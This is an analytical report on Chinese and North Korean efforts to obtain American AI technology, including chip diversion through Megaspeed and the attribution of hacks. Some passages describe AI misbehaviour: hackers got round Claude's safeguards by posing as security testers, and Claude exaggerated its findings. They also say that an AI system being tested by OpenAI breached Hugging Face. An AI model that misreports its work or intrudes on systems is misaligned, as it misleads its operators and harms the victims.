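*Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, measured some of the effects by surveying 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving goes. But the paper also found from publication records that more scientists of Chinese origin were moving back to China. Better jobs there and the pandemic probably explain part of the increase. Still, any scientist who moved because of the investigations took skills to China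 that the initiative was meant to keep out of the country's reach.

### Why screening produces mostly false alarms

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to help willing AI companies vet their personnel. When many people are vetted for a rare offence, even a fairly accurate process can flag more innocent people than guilty ones.

Suppose AI companies employ 20,000 people, ten of whom are stealing secrets for a foreign government. A screening test catches 90% of the thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

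| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent employees | about 1,000 | about 18,990 | 19,990 |

The test flags about 1,009 people, and only nine of them are thieves. A flagged employee therefore has a 0.9% chance of being guilty, although the test is right about 95% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of employees are thieves, and the test flags a share *s* of thieves and *f* of innocent people, then

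P(thief | flagged) = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

When *p* is tiny, the innocent people counted in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the thieves. For half of the flagged employees to be guilty, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 2,200 innocent employees.

National origin is a far worse test. Suppose that 6,000 of the 20,000 employees were born in China and that, to make the case for suspicion as strong as possible, all ten thieves are among them. Investigating all 6,000 would still mean investigating 5,990 innocent people, or 599 for each thief. It would also miss anyone spying for Russia or a Gulf state.

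A second, independent check helps a great deal. If investigators applied another test of the same accuracy to the 1,009 flagged employees, about eight thieves and 50 innocent people would remain flagged, and the chance that any one of them was guilty would rise to 14%. But the second check must use different evidence, because asking two officials whether the same trip to China is suspicious is not much better than asking one.

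Real reports of suspicious contacts lead to actual cases more often than this imaginary test does, because someone has already noticed something odd. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors with access to classified work, received more than 22,000 such reports in its latest year and identified about 2,900 incidents in which foreigners sought sensitive technology, according to IANS. If each incident came from a separate report, about 13% of the reports led to one. Most of the rest may have been harmless or too vague to judge.

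Google first detected an upload by Ding to a personal account. It then learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as another company's chief executive, and finally found his older uploads in its records. Few innocent employees would leave that combination of evidence. Google had logged the older uploads as they happened but did not find them until almost eight months after they ended.

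## Megaspeed, Nvidia chips and claims from unnamed officials

Finished chips are more useful to a Chinese AI developer than stolen chip designs. The United States bars Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, from selling its best chips to China. In late 2026, the best-known company suspected of helping China get around that ban was Megaspeed, based in Singapore. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) calls it the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. Investigators want to know whether its chips reached China, and unnamed US officials allege that some of its executives had ties to Chinese intelligence. Import records give good grounds for suspecting that the chips reached China, although they do not show where the chips ended up. The public evidence for the alleged intelligence ties is much weaker.

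### Why chips matter and how the rules have changed

Compute is probably the main limit on Chinese developers, so the quality of China's own chips matters a great deal. In December 2025, a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) addressed reports that Huawei's chips increasingly rivalled Nvidia's. White House officials had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. But Huawei's system used 384 chips and Nvidia's used 72, or more than five Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, also argued that Huawei's flagship chip seemed to have been made in Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025).

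The US government first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Biden administration later wrote a rule requiring permits for chip exports to much of the world, including Southeast Asia, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised that decision as "a great reversal of a wrong policy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). In April 2025 the Trump administration had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, but by August the White House was suggesting it would relent, The National (2025) reported. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% charge, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025).

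Beijing limits the trade too. It reportedly blocked imports of the H20 over suspected "backdoor features", which Nvidia says its chips do not have.

Buyers get round the remaining ban in three main ways. A company in a third country can buy chips and resell them to China. A buyer can lie about who will use the chips. A Chinese company can also rent computing power in a foreign data centre instead of importing chips. Tom's Hardware describes American cases in which smugglers misdeclared shipments, hid behind shell companies or took the chips out of servers after an inspection.

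Unlike smuggling chips, renting them is generally allowed under the rules. Megaspeed has rented out capacity in its Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba, according to *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang was* (TechSpot, 2026). Senator Tim Scott listed "remote access workarounds" alongside smuggling when he opened a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026), but a company that rents chips in Malaysia may be obeying the law as written. Chinese developers evidently expect that law to change, since *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026) found them hurrying to reserve capacity in November.

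False end users can be a problem even in permitted sales. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell them H200s through two intermediaries, Maginfra and New Matrix, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). When asked about reports that the intermediaries might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Such diversion would matter if Washington approved a sale to one Chinese company and the chips went to the military instead.

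### How many chips smugglers bring in

In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied largely on press reports of particular deals and had to allow for unreported ones. For comparison, industry analysts estimated that Nvidia legally sold about a million H20 chips to China in 2024. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

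These totals hide a difference in quality, since smugglers mostly deal in chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China openly. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100, a common target, does about 6.7 times as many calculations per second as the H20 in a number format often used for training. If all the smuggled chips had been H100s, they would have had the same raw computing power as these numbers of H20s:

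| Smuggled H100s | Equivalent in H20s |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67,000 |
| 140,000 | 940,000 |
| 300,000 | 2 million |

On the middle estimate, smuggling added nearly as much raw computing power in 2024 as all legal H20 sales. This comparison understates the H20's usefulness for running finished models, because fast memory matters more for that work and the H20 has plenty of it. The estimates also predate the decision to allow H200 sales, so they are a poor guide to the balance between smuggled and legal chips in late 2026.

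### What Megaspeed bought and what inspectors saw

Purchase records are the strongest evidence in the Megaspeed case, because companies create them in ordinary trade, usually before anyone makes an accusation. Megaspeed was a subsidiary of the Chinese video-game company 7Road until 2023. Business filings summarised in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Its legal owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and the same two people are the only listed officers of both firms. Nvidia has said Megaspeed had no shareholders in China. The filings are consistent with that, but a company register does not show who supplied the money.

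According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia's products and planned to buy another $3.2 billion, then stopped in July 2025 as investigations widened. Crypto News Navigator, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when the Biden-era permit rule was due to start. Both a smuggler and an honest cloud company would have hurried to buy before that date. The timing is hard to reconcile with the $3 billion of assets Megaspeed reported for 2024, unless those assets included advance payments or the $2 billion purchase figure is too low.

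Bloomberg's most serious finding was that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The number that went to China would be:

diverted = imported − seen in inspections − held or sold lawfully elsewhere

It is not known how many chips, if any, Megaspeed had in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. If these accounted for the whole gap, Megaspeed diverted nothing. According to *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer* (Shalev, 2026), Teter testified that inspections had shown a real cloud business. Even if that is true, a real cloud business can still send some of its chips to China. After Bloomberg's report, Malaysia's investment and trade ministry said there was so far no clear evidence of violations.

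According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026), Megaspeed then refused to let Nvidia into its Malaysian sites, and Teter had it added to Nvidia's "no-sell" list in October 2025. The refusal made an innocent explanation harder to check. Nvidia does not automatically tell the manufacturers that build and sell servers with its chips when it blocks a customer, which weakens the list. Teter also said that in 2025 he might not have taken 50 missing Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced at the time, as a sign of smuggling, but the gap Bloomberg found was hundreds of times larger.

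### Criminal charges and testimony

A criminal charge would be the next strongest evidence, but neither American nor Singaporean prosecutors have announced one against Megaspeed or Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), the former executive at the centre of the spying allegations. Singapore's police are investigating the company over "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". Fortune (2025) reported that their separate case about servers containing Nvidia chips was not tied directly to American export controls.

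Other prosecutions show that chip smuggling happens. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, though their pleas are not evidence about Megaspeed.

Testimony from Nvidia's leaders is useful mainly as evidence of what the company knew. In 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, he told senators that, regretfully, he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

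Huang was more careful about Megaspeed. On 1 December he wrote to House investigators, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." Two days later, he told the Senate in writing, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, points out that the second version describes only what he believed, so proof of diversion would not necessarily contradict it. In the Senate statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang also denied ever giving Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, and said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought was diverting them.

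Teter and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave different accounts of when Huang learned of the sales block. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away", but Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). Their disagreement is irrelevant to where the chips went.

Documents from the time would be better evidence than either man's memory. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia knew the Commerce Department was checking on chips shipped to Megaspeed in late 2024, and that a Republican senator has demanded the department's letters to Nvidia. The letters could show what officials told the company and when.

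### Intelligence that officials describe anonymously

The spying allegation comes from unnamed US officials. According to a memo that circulated among senior policymakers in the spring, described by TechSpot citing the New York Times, China's Ministry of State Security had recruited Alice Huang to learn about American AI chips and possibly to influence Nvidia's chief executive. On 8 December, the newspaper reported that several current and former Megaspeed executives had kept in touch with the ministry and some may have worked as its assets. The officials did not name these executives or describe what they discussed with the ministry, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China’s spy agency*.

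The Business Times reported that Beijing has denied Alice Huang was a spy, although China's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, was not aware of the reports about other executives and accused the United States of "abusing export controls". Megaspeed said it was cooperating with the US government. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, said customers do not ask the company to press Washington over its chip policy on China.

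Officials who have read intelligence reports know more than most people who comment on the case, but they are passing on someone else's judgement, and readers cannot tell whether it came from an intercepted call, an informant or an inference. "May have worked as assets" does not indicate how likely this is, and "contact" could mean anything from taking orders to answering questions from an agency that Chinese law obliges companies to help. The officials' account gains some credibility because they also said they had seen no evidence that the ministry set up Megaspeed as a front, which someone trying only to build a case would probably have left out.

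Alice Huang's role at the company is also uncertain. The Business Times calls her its founder, AsiaOne cites reports that she was managing director for eight months until November 2023, and Tom's Hardware says she left around July 2025. TechSpot reports that Megaspeed began buying chips in 2024, which would be after she left her post if the November 2023 date is correct.

In October 2026, Singapore's home affairs ministry objected to remarks in the Wall Street Journal that Singaporean authorities were investigating Alice Huang's alleged links to Chinese intelligence. The ministry said that neither the government nor its officials had said this and that "there were no such investigations", but it confirmed that the inquiry into Megaspeed was continuing.

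On 5 November, Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees wrote to Jensen Huang requesting a briefing. In its announcement of the letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP called Alice Huang "a publicly reported Chinese intelligence asset" (*Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang*, 2026). The headline drops the words "publicly reported". The chairmen cited "recent reports" as the basis for their concern.

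A letter that rests on press reports adds no new evidence to them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

odds after the letter = odds before × P(letter | allegation true) / P(letter | allegation false)

If the chairmen wrote their letter in response to the news reports, they would have written it whether or not the reports were right, so the letter does not make the reports more likely to be true. Rick Crawford, who chairs the intelligence committee, may have seen classified material, and perhaps he would not have signed if it contradicted the reports. That would make the reports slightly more likely to be true, but the announcement does not mention any such material.

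Much the same thing happened a year earlier. On 9 October 2025, the New York Times published a report on Megaspeed citing more than six current and former officials and other people, all anonymous, according to *Nvidia supplier Megaspeed under U.S. scrutiny for China ties* (2025). Four days later, a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) referred to "a recent report" and urged the Commerce Department to act. The letter called the video-game company 7Road a "Chinese government-owned cloud company". The article and the letter rely on the same sources, so they are not two separate pieces of evidence.

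### What the allegations would prove

If every allegation were true, Chinese intelligence would have had assets inside Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia while that customer sent restricted chips to China. This would be the strongest public sign so far that the Chinese state takes part in acquiring American AI technology. It would not prove that the ministry ordered the diversion, since its officers might only have gathered information from people who were smuggling for profit. It would also not prove that Alice Huang influenced American policy, since Nvidia stood to earn billions of dollars from sales in China and had reason to seek them without her encouragement.

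If the diversion claim alone were true, the case would show that one buyer could evade the export controls on a large scale. Tens of thousands of chips would be a substantial share of CNAS's middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The case would also strengthen the argument for tracking chips after sale, which Nvidia says it has begun to do with a system called Fleet Intelligence. But it would be evidence of Chinese demand, not of a government plan, and would suggest that Chinese developers still depend on American hardware. Stopping the smuggling would not end that dependence or cut off the supply as long as Chinese companies can lawfully rent the same chips in Southeast Asia.

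## Hacking of AI companies and the problem of attribution

A hacker who copied the weights of a leading American model would give a Chinese developer the whole model, far more than it could get from copied answers or smuggled chips. No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has done this. The CrowdStrike statistic often cited as evidence that China hacks American companies for their AI counts intrusions at technology companies of every kind, whatever the hackers were after. Anthropic's best-known hacking accusation, from November 2025, concerns hackers who used its Claude model to attack other organisations. In both cases, the public also has to trust the company's judgement of who the hackers were.

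### How investigators attribute an intrusion

Intruders leave traces, such as the addresses they connect from and the software they run. Investigators group together intrusions that share enough of these traces. They then try to work out where the hackers are, whether they belong to a known group and whether a government employs them. At each step, the evidence has other possible explanations:

| Judgement | Typical evidence | What else could explain it |
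|---|---|---|
| The same hackers carried out several intrusions | Shared servers, tools and habits | Different hackers rented the same server or downloaded the same tool |
| The hackers are in a particular country | Working hours, holidays, language | They live elsewhere in the time zone, or are imitating someone |
| They belong to a known group | Overlap with its earlier attacks | Groups share tools and suppliers, or the earlier attribution was wrong |
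| A government directs or pays them | Choice of targets, intercepted orders, payments | They chose the targets themselves and hoped to sell what they found |

Evidence is most useful when few other hackers would have left it. A custom tool that only one group has ever used is almost enough to identify that group, but investigators learn very little from a free tool that thousands of people have downloaded. The hours when hackers work are weak evidence of their country, because all of China keeps the same time as Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. An intercepted order from a ministry could directly settle whether a government ordered the attack, but intelligence agencies rarely publish such intercepts.

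As with the five-part threat claim, the probabilities multiply. If an investigator is 95% sure that one group carried out a set of attacks, 90% sure that such a group would be Chinese and 80% sure that the state would then be directing it, the chance that a Chinese state group was responsible is about 68%. State direction is especially hard to judge in China because, as Joseph Lin testified, contractors there hack both on state orders and on their own initiative.

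The sophistication of an attack is poor evidence of who carried it out. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, reported a sophisticated intrusion by an AI system of unknown origin, and OpenAI then traced the intrusion to models it was testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

### China's 58% and North Korea's 47%

In June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions at technology companies to groups linked to China. The figure covers the year to 31 March 2026. In the same study, a single North Korean group, Famous Chollima, accounted for 47%, which TechRadar reported under the headline *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry*. The two shares add up to more than 105%, so they cannot be parts of the same total.

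CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima out of the total when it calculated China's share. The group places North Korean IT workers in jobs at foreign companies, and CrowdStrike thought its many cases would skew the comparison, according to TechInformed's *China-linked groups drove 58% of state tech intrusions* (2026). The 47% is a share of a total that includes these cases.

If both figures count the same kind of event, the group's cases can be added back. The other cases then make up 53% of the total, and China's share is 0.585 × 0.53, or about 31%:

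| Country | Share without Famous Chollima, as published | Share with it, as calculated here |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | about 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | about 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | about 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | about 3% |

With Famous Chollima included, North Korea's share almost exactly matches the share in CrowdStrike's headline for China. The calculation is probably sound. CrowdStrike's summary describes "targeted" intrusions for China and "hands-on-keyboard" operations for Famous Chollima, which could be different things, but its *China Targets Technology to Steal AI Capabilities It Can't Build* (2026), a podcast page, calls the Chinese cases "interactive intrusions", the term its press release uses for the North Korean ones.

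CrowdStrike says the IT workers mainly want money, so leaving them out makes sense when measuring which states spy on technology companies, but less so when measuring which state's people are most often inside those companies' networks. The press release gives both percentages without mentioning the exclusion.

Neither figure is a share of "all attacks", despite TechRadar's headline. Criminals carried out 65% of the hands-on intrusions at technology companies, so states carried out at most 35%. Famous Chollima therefore accounted for at most about 16% of all such intrusions, and China for at most about 11%.

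CrowdStrike's announcements do not give the number of cases, but the smallest total that produces all four published shares is 41, made up of 24 Chinese intrusions, nine North Korean, six Iranian and two Russian. If that is the real total, reclassifying a single case would change a country's share by more than two percentage points. The real total may well be a multiple of 41. If there were only 41 cases besides Famous Chollima's, that group would have only about 36 in the technology sector, while Slashdot's *CrowdStrike Investigated 320 North Korean IT Worker Cases In the Past Year* reports more than 320 incidents across all sectors in an earlier 12-month period.

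### How many of the cases involved AI

In its announcements, CrowdStrike does not say how many of the intruders took, or tried to take, a model, training data or AI research. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that CrowdStrike named none of the targeted companies and that its definition of the technology sector covers hardware, semiconductors, software, IT services and consulting. An intrusion at a firm that manages other companies' email would therefore count the same as one at OpenAI.

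CrowdStrike gives three examples of Chinese activity, and none is clearly aimed at AI. Sunrise Panda ("Panda" is CrowdStrike's label for groups linked to China) targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give access to government messages. Murky Panda tried common passwords at more than 340 organisations in several industries. Warp Panda kept long-term access to North American technology companies, but CrowdStrike does not say what it was looking for. The firm also says that Chinese hackers break into technology suppliers to reach their customers, so they would have a reason to target the sector even if it had no AI worth stealing.

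CrowdStrike infers the link to AI from Chinese policy. In its summary, the company reasons that because China wants to be self-sufficient in important technologies, AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target". This is plausible, but in its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) presents it as a finding, under the headline "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". In the same release, Adam Meyers, who leads the firm's work on hacking groups, says that China's spying demonstrates "that AI capabilities are the prize", but the spying can demonstrate this only if the spies were after AI.

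The Washington Times (2026) then reported that Chinese hackers were "increasing cyberattacks aimed at stealing advanced artificial intelligence technology", but a 58% share in one year does not show that attacks increased. China's embassy in Washington rejected the study as "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity".

CrowdStrike has published at least one count that involves AI. On a page about its 2026 threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) says that the North Korean group Stardust Chollima poisoned 131 AI framework packages, which are ready-made components for building AI software. Poisoning a package is a way to reach the people who install it, so the count does not show that anyone stole a model.

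### The hackers who used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Hackers used the Claude Code programming tool against about 30 organisations around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of these. To get around Claude's safeguards, they pretended to be carrying out legitimate security tests. Anthropic banned their accounts over the ten days after it detected the operation, and told the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

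Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, thought the operation would otherwise have needed about ten people. But Klein also said that people had done the hardest part, building the system that directed Claude, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. They also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. A day after the announcement, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", as the true rate was often several per second.

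Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, but its 13-page report included none of the evidence for this judgement. Anthropic could read the hackers' instructions to Claude, which investigators of an ordinary break-in would not have, but it did not say what language the instructions were in.

Klein gave CyberScoop some of the reasons for the attribution. The most important is that the hackers' servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. This could be strong evidence, but Klein did not name the groups or describe the overlap. Similar tools would be weak evidence, because these hackers relied overwhelmingly on free ones. Klein also said that the targets matched the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, but the same targets would interest other spy agencies, and some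 would interest criminals.

The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. This suggests they had salaried jobs, though a private contractor's staff might keep the same hours as a ministry's. It is unclear which holiday this was, because China had no nationwide public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025, and Anthropic should have finished banning the accounts by then. Either the operation began months before Anthropic noticed it, or the hackers stopped for a lesser occasion, such as the 3 September anniversary of Japan's defeat. Klein said there was further evidence that he could not discuss.

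### Criticism and later accounts of the Claude campaign

Many security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical details, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that let other organisations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that American and allied agencies had recently published detailed indicators for other Chinese state-sponsored spying. One consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that the report contained no "attribution hint".

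Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories. That may have protected those organisations, but it gives the public little reason to trust the attribution. If Anthropic had published the indicators, a rival security firm could have compared the servers with its own records and said whether it agreed.

Other critics doubted that AI had made much difference. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that existing defences could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated. These are fair criticisms of the claim that AI did something new, but they don't address whether the hackers were Chinese.

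Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. Saade suggested that they wanted to be caught, to send Washington a message. A simpler possible explanation is that they wanted the better tool, since the best open-weight models still trailed closed American ones by months in hacking. Chinese companies also used Claude on a large scale despite Anthropic's ban, which makes the hackers' choice less surprising.

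China's foreign ministry said that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. No outside investigator seems to have published independent evidence for or against Anthropic's attribution. Later accounts mostly repeat it, sometimes with changes:

| Account | How it describes the hackers or their targets |
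|---|---|
| Anthropic, 13 November 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, with "high confidence", and "roughly thirty global targets" |
| House Committee on Homeland Security, 26 November 2025 | State-sponsored and backed by China, citing Anthropic's report |
| Logan Graham of Anthropic, December 2025 | "CCP-sponsored", meaning sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party |
| Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training company | Sponsored by the Communist Party, with "approximately 30 US targets" |
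| MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of hacking methods | "A likely China nexus espionage actor" |

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which invited Anthropic to a hearing, repeated the company's judgement. Graham (2025) used the phrase about the party on the witness form for that hearing. Lee's summary of the testimony, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, recasts all the targets as American. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* refers to a "nexus" with China, which is more cautious than Anthropic's judgement because it need not mean that the state was in charge.

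The hackers likely worked for the Chinese state. Confidence in that judgement is low, because Anthropic has kept nearly all the evidence to itself.

Anthropic gave outsiders more information in a later case. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) connects another set of hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and gives the online name of a Russian-speaking member. Other investigators have tracked Midnight Blizzard for years and can compare their findings with Anthropic's, whereas GTG-1002 was previously unknown. The report also warns that hackers can now use AI to get around defences that look for known tools. If they can replace their tools that easily, investigators will find it harder to recognise a group by its tools.

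### Break-ins at AI laboratories

The best-known break-in at a leading AI laboratory happened at OpenAI in early 2023. A hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker is not thought to have reached training data, algorithms or customer information. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public, because no customer or partner data had been stolen and the hacker seemed to be an individual with no government ties.

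The New York Times revealed the breach at OpenAI in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, argued that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. That is a reasonable criticism of the company's security but not evidence that China broke in. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told ITPro there was a strong possibility that the breach was "not the only one", but did not identify another.

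No state is confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model, but that is only mildly reassuring. OpenAI kept a much smaller theft from the public for about a year, and a company might never notice a careful thief. The size of the files helps defenders somewhat. At 100 megabits per second, copying a three-terabyte model would take almost three days. A slower transfer would be harder to spot but would give the company more time to find it.

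One way American companies can check for stolen weights is to compare their own with the weights that most leading Chinese developers publish. A copied model would normally remain recognisably similar to the original even after further training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced a match, which makes it unlikely that the main Chinese open-weight models are stolen copies. The comparison would not reveal a stolen model that a Chinese agency or company kept for its own use.

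## North Korea's own AI research and military programme

North Korea's AI programme goes back almost 30 years and now has the ruling party's formal backing, although the US intelligence agencies' public assessment for 2026 mentions no North Korean AI system. North Korean researchers publish small-scale work, and the army probably has some drones that can recognise targets. But nothing public suggests that the country could train a model anywhere near the frontier, so there is almost no chance that it will soon challenge American leadership in AI. It can still endanger South Korea with AI-guided weapons, which need far less computing power than a frontier model.

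### From a Go program to party policy

North Korean scientists were publishing on neural networks by 1997, and in 1998 the country had Eunbyul, a program that plays the board game Go. Hyuk Kim's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes later developments. It was published by 38 North, a website about North Korea run by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In 2013, the government founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which has been part of the Ministry of Information Industry since 2021. Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for speech recognition, machine interpretation and big data in 2014, and many other universities have started AI courses since 2018. In 2020, a North Korean company launched two mobile phones that it said could recognise faces, voices, fingerprints and text.

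The armed forces later became a more prominent part of the programme. In August 2025, the army's General Staff ordered every branch to plan AI-based combat systems before the next party congress, according to Daily NK's *From drones to nukes*, which relies on one anonymous military source. At that congress, in February 2026, the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, promised "various AI unmanned attack complexes", which probably include drones, according to the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen in 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea's Ninth Party Congress* (2026). In QOSHE's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), the political scientist Khang Vu writes that no earlier congress had emphasised military AI, and that this one made it official policy for every service, including the nuclear forces.

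State media published only a summary of Kim Jong Un's report to the congress. It includes the boast that "our enemies don't know what we're planning" and gives almost no information about which AI weapons work.

The party's civilian AI plans are also meant to serve the state. In June 2026, official newspapers presented AI mainly as a way to develop the country and strengthen the government's authority, according to NK Insider's *North Korea isn't building the next ChatGPT. It's building something else*. A government with those aims has little reason to spend heavily on catching up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

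### Counting papers and co-authors

Outsiders can rarely check North Korean claims in person, so Hyuk Kim worked from what North Koreans publish. For the first study, in January 2024, Kim read scientific journals and state media. For the second, 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*, published that August, Kim counted papers and mapped their foreign co-authors. The Institute for the Study of War notes that outsiders lost a source of information in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations panel that investigated sanctions breaches.

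Hyuk Kim drew up about 800 keywords to decide what counted as AI, taking them from North Korea's official technical standards and the index of an AI textbook. Kim then searched an international database of peer-reviewed papers for work published between 2017 and 2023, and removed South Korean institutions that the database had wrongly listed as North Korean.

The search found 161 North Korean papers, which put the country 145th out of 160, about level with Togo. China had about 860,000, more than 5,000 times as many. North Korean scientists had co-authors at 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries. About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors. Many of the papers co-written with other countries did not directly involve AI.

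A UN resolution of November 2016 bans most scientific cooperation with North Korea, but joint papers published since then do not necessarily breach it. A 2017 paper on controlling the motors in industrial robots had four authors, from North Korea, China and an American university. The same four had published on the subject in 2016 with some of the same Chinese grants, so they may have finished the work before the ban. Such motors can also power drones, although Hyuk Kim found no sign that any of the collaborations had a direct military use.

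The count of 161 may include papers that have little to do with AI, because some of the keywords are general statistical methods. It also misses papers in North Korea's domestic journals, which the database leaves out. One of these journals, *Information Science*, published the most military-focused paper in Hyuk Kim's first study. Secret research would not appear in any journal. Even so, these omissions are unlikely to hide a leading research programme. If the domestic journals contained ten times as many North Korean AI papers as the database, China would still have published nearly 500 times as many as North Korea.

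### Wargames, reactors and cameras

The paper in *Information Science*, from 2022, describes software that learns to fight simulated battles through reinforcement learning. Hyuk Kim reports that the program's reward depended on three things: whether it won, what share of its shells hit the enemy, and how long it survived. One simple way to combine them would be

R = a · W + b · (hits / shells fired) + c · (time survived / length of battle),

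where W is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and a, b and c are weights that the designers choose. Their choice matters a great deal. With equal weights of 1, a program that hides throughout the battle and hits with its only shell scores 2 without winning. A program that wins, but hits with only a quarter of its shells and is dead by half-time, scores 1.75. The first would learn to hide.

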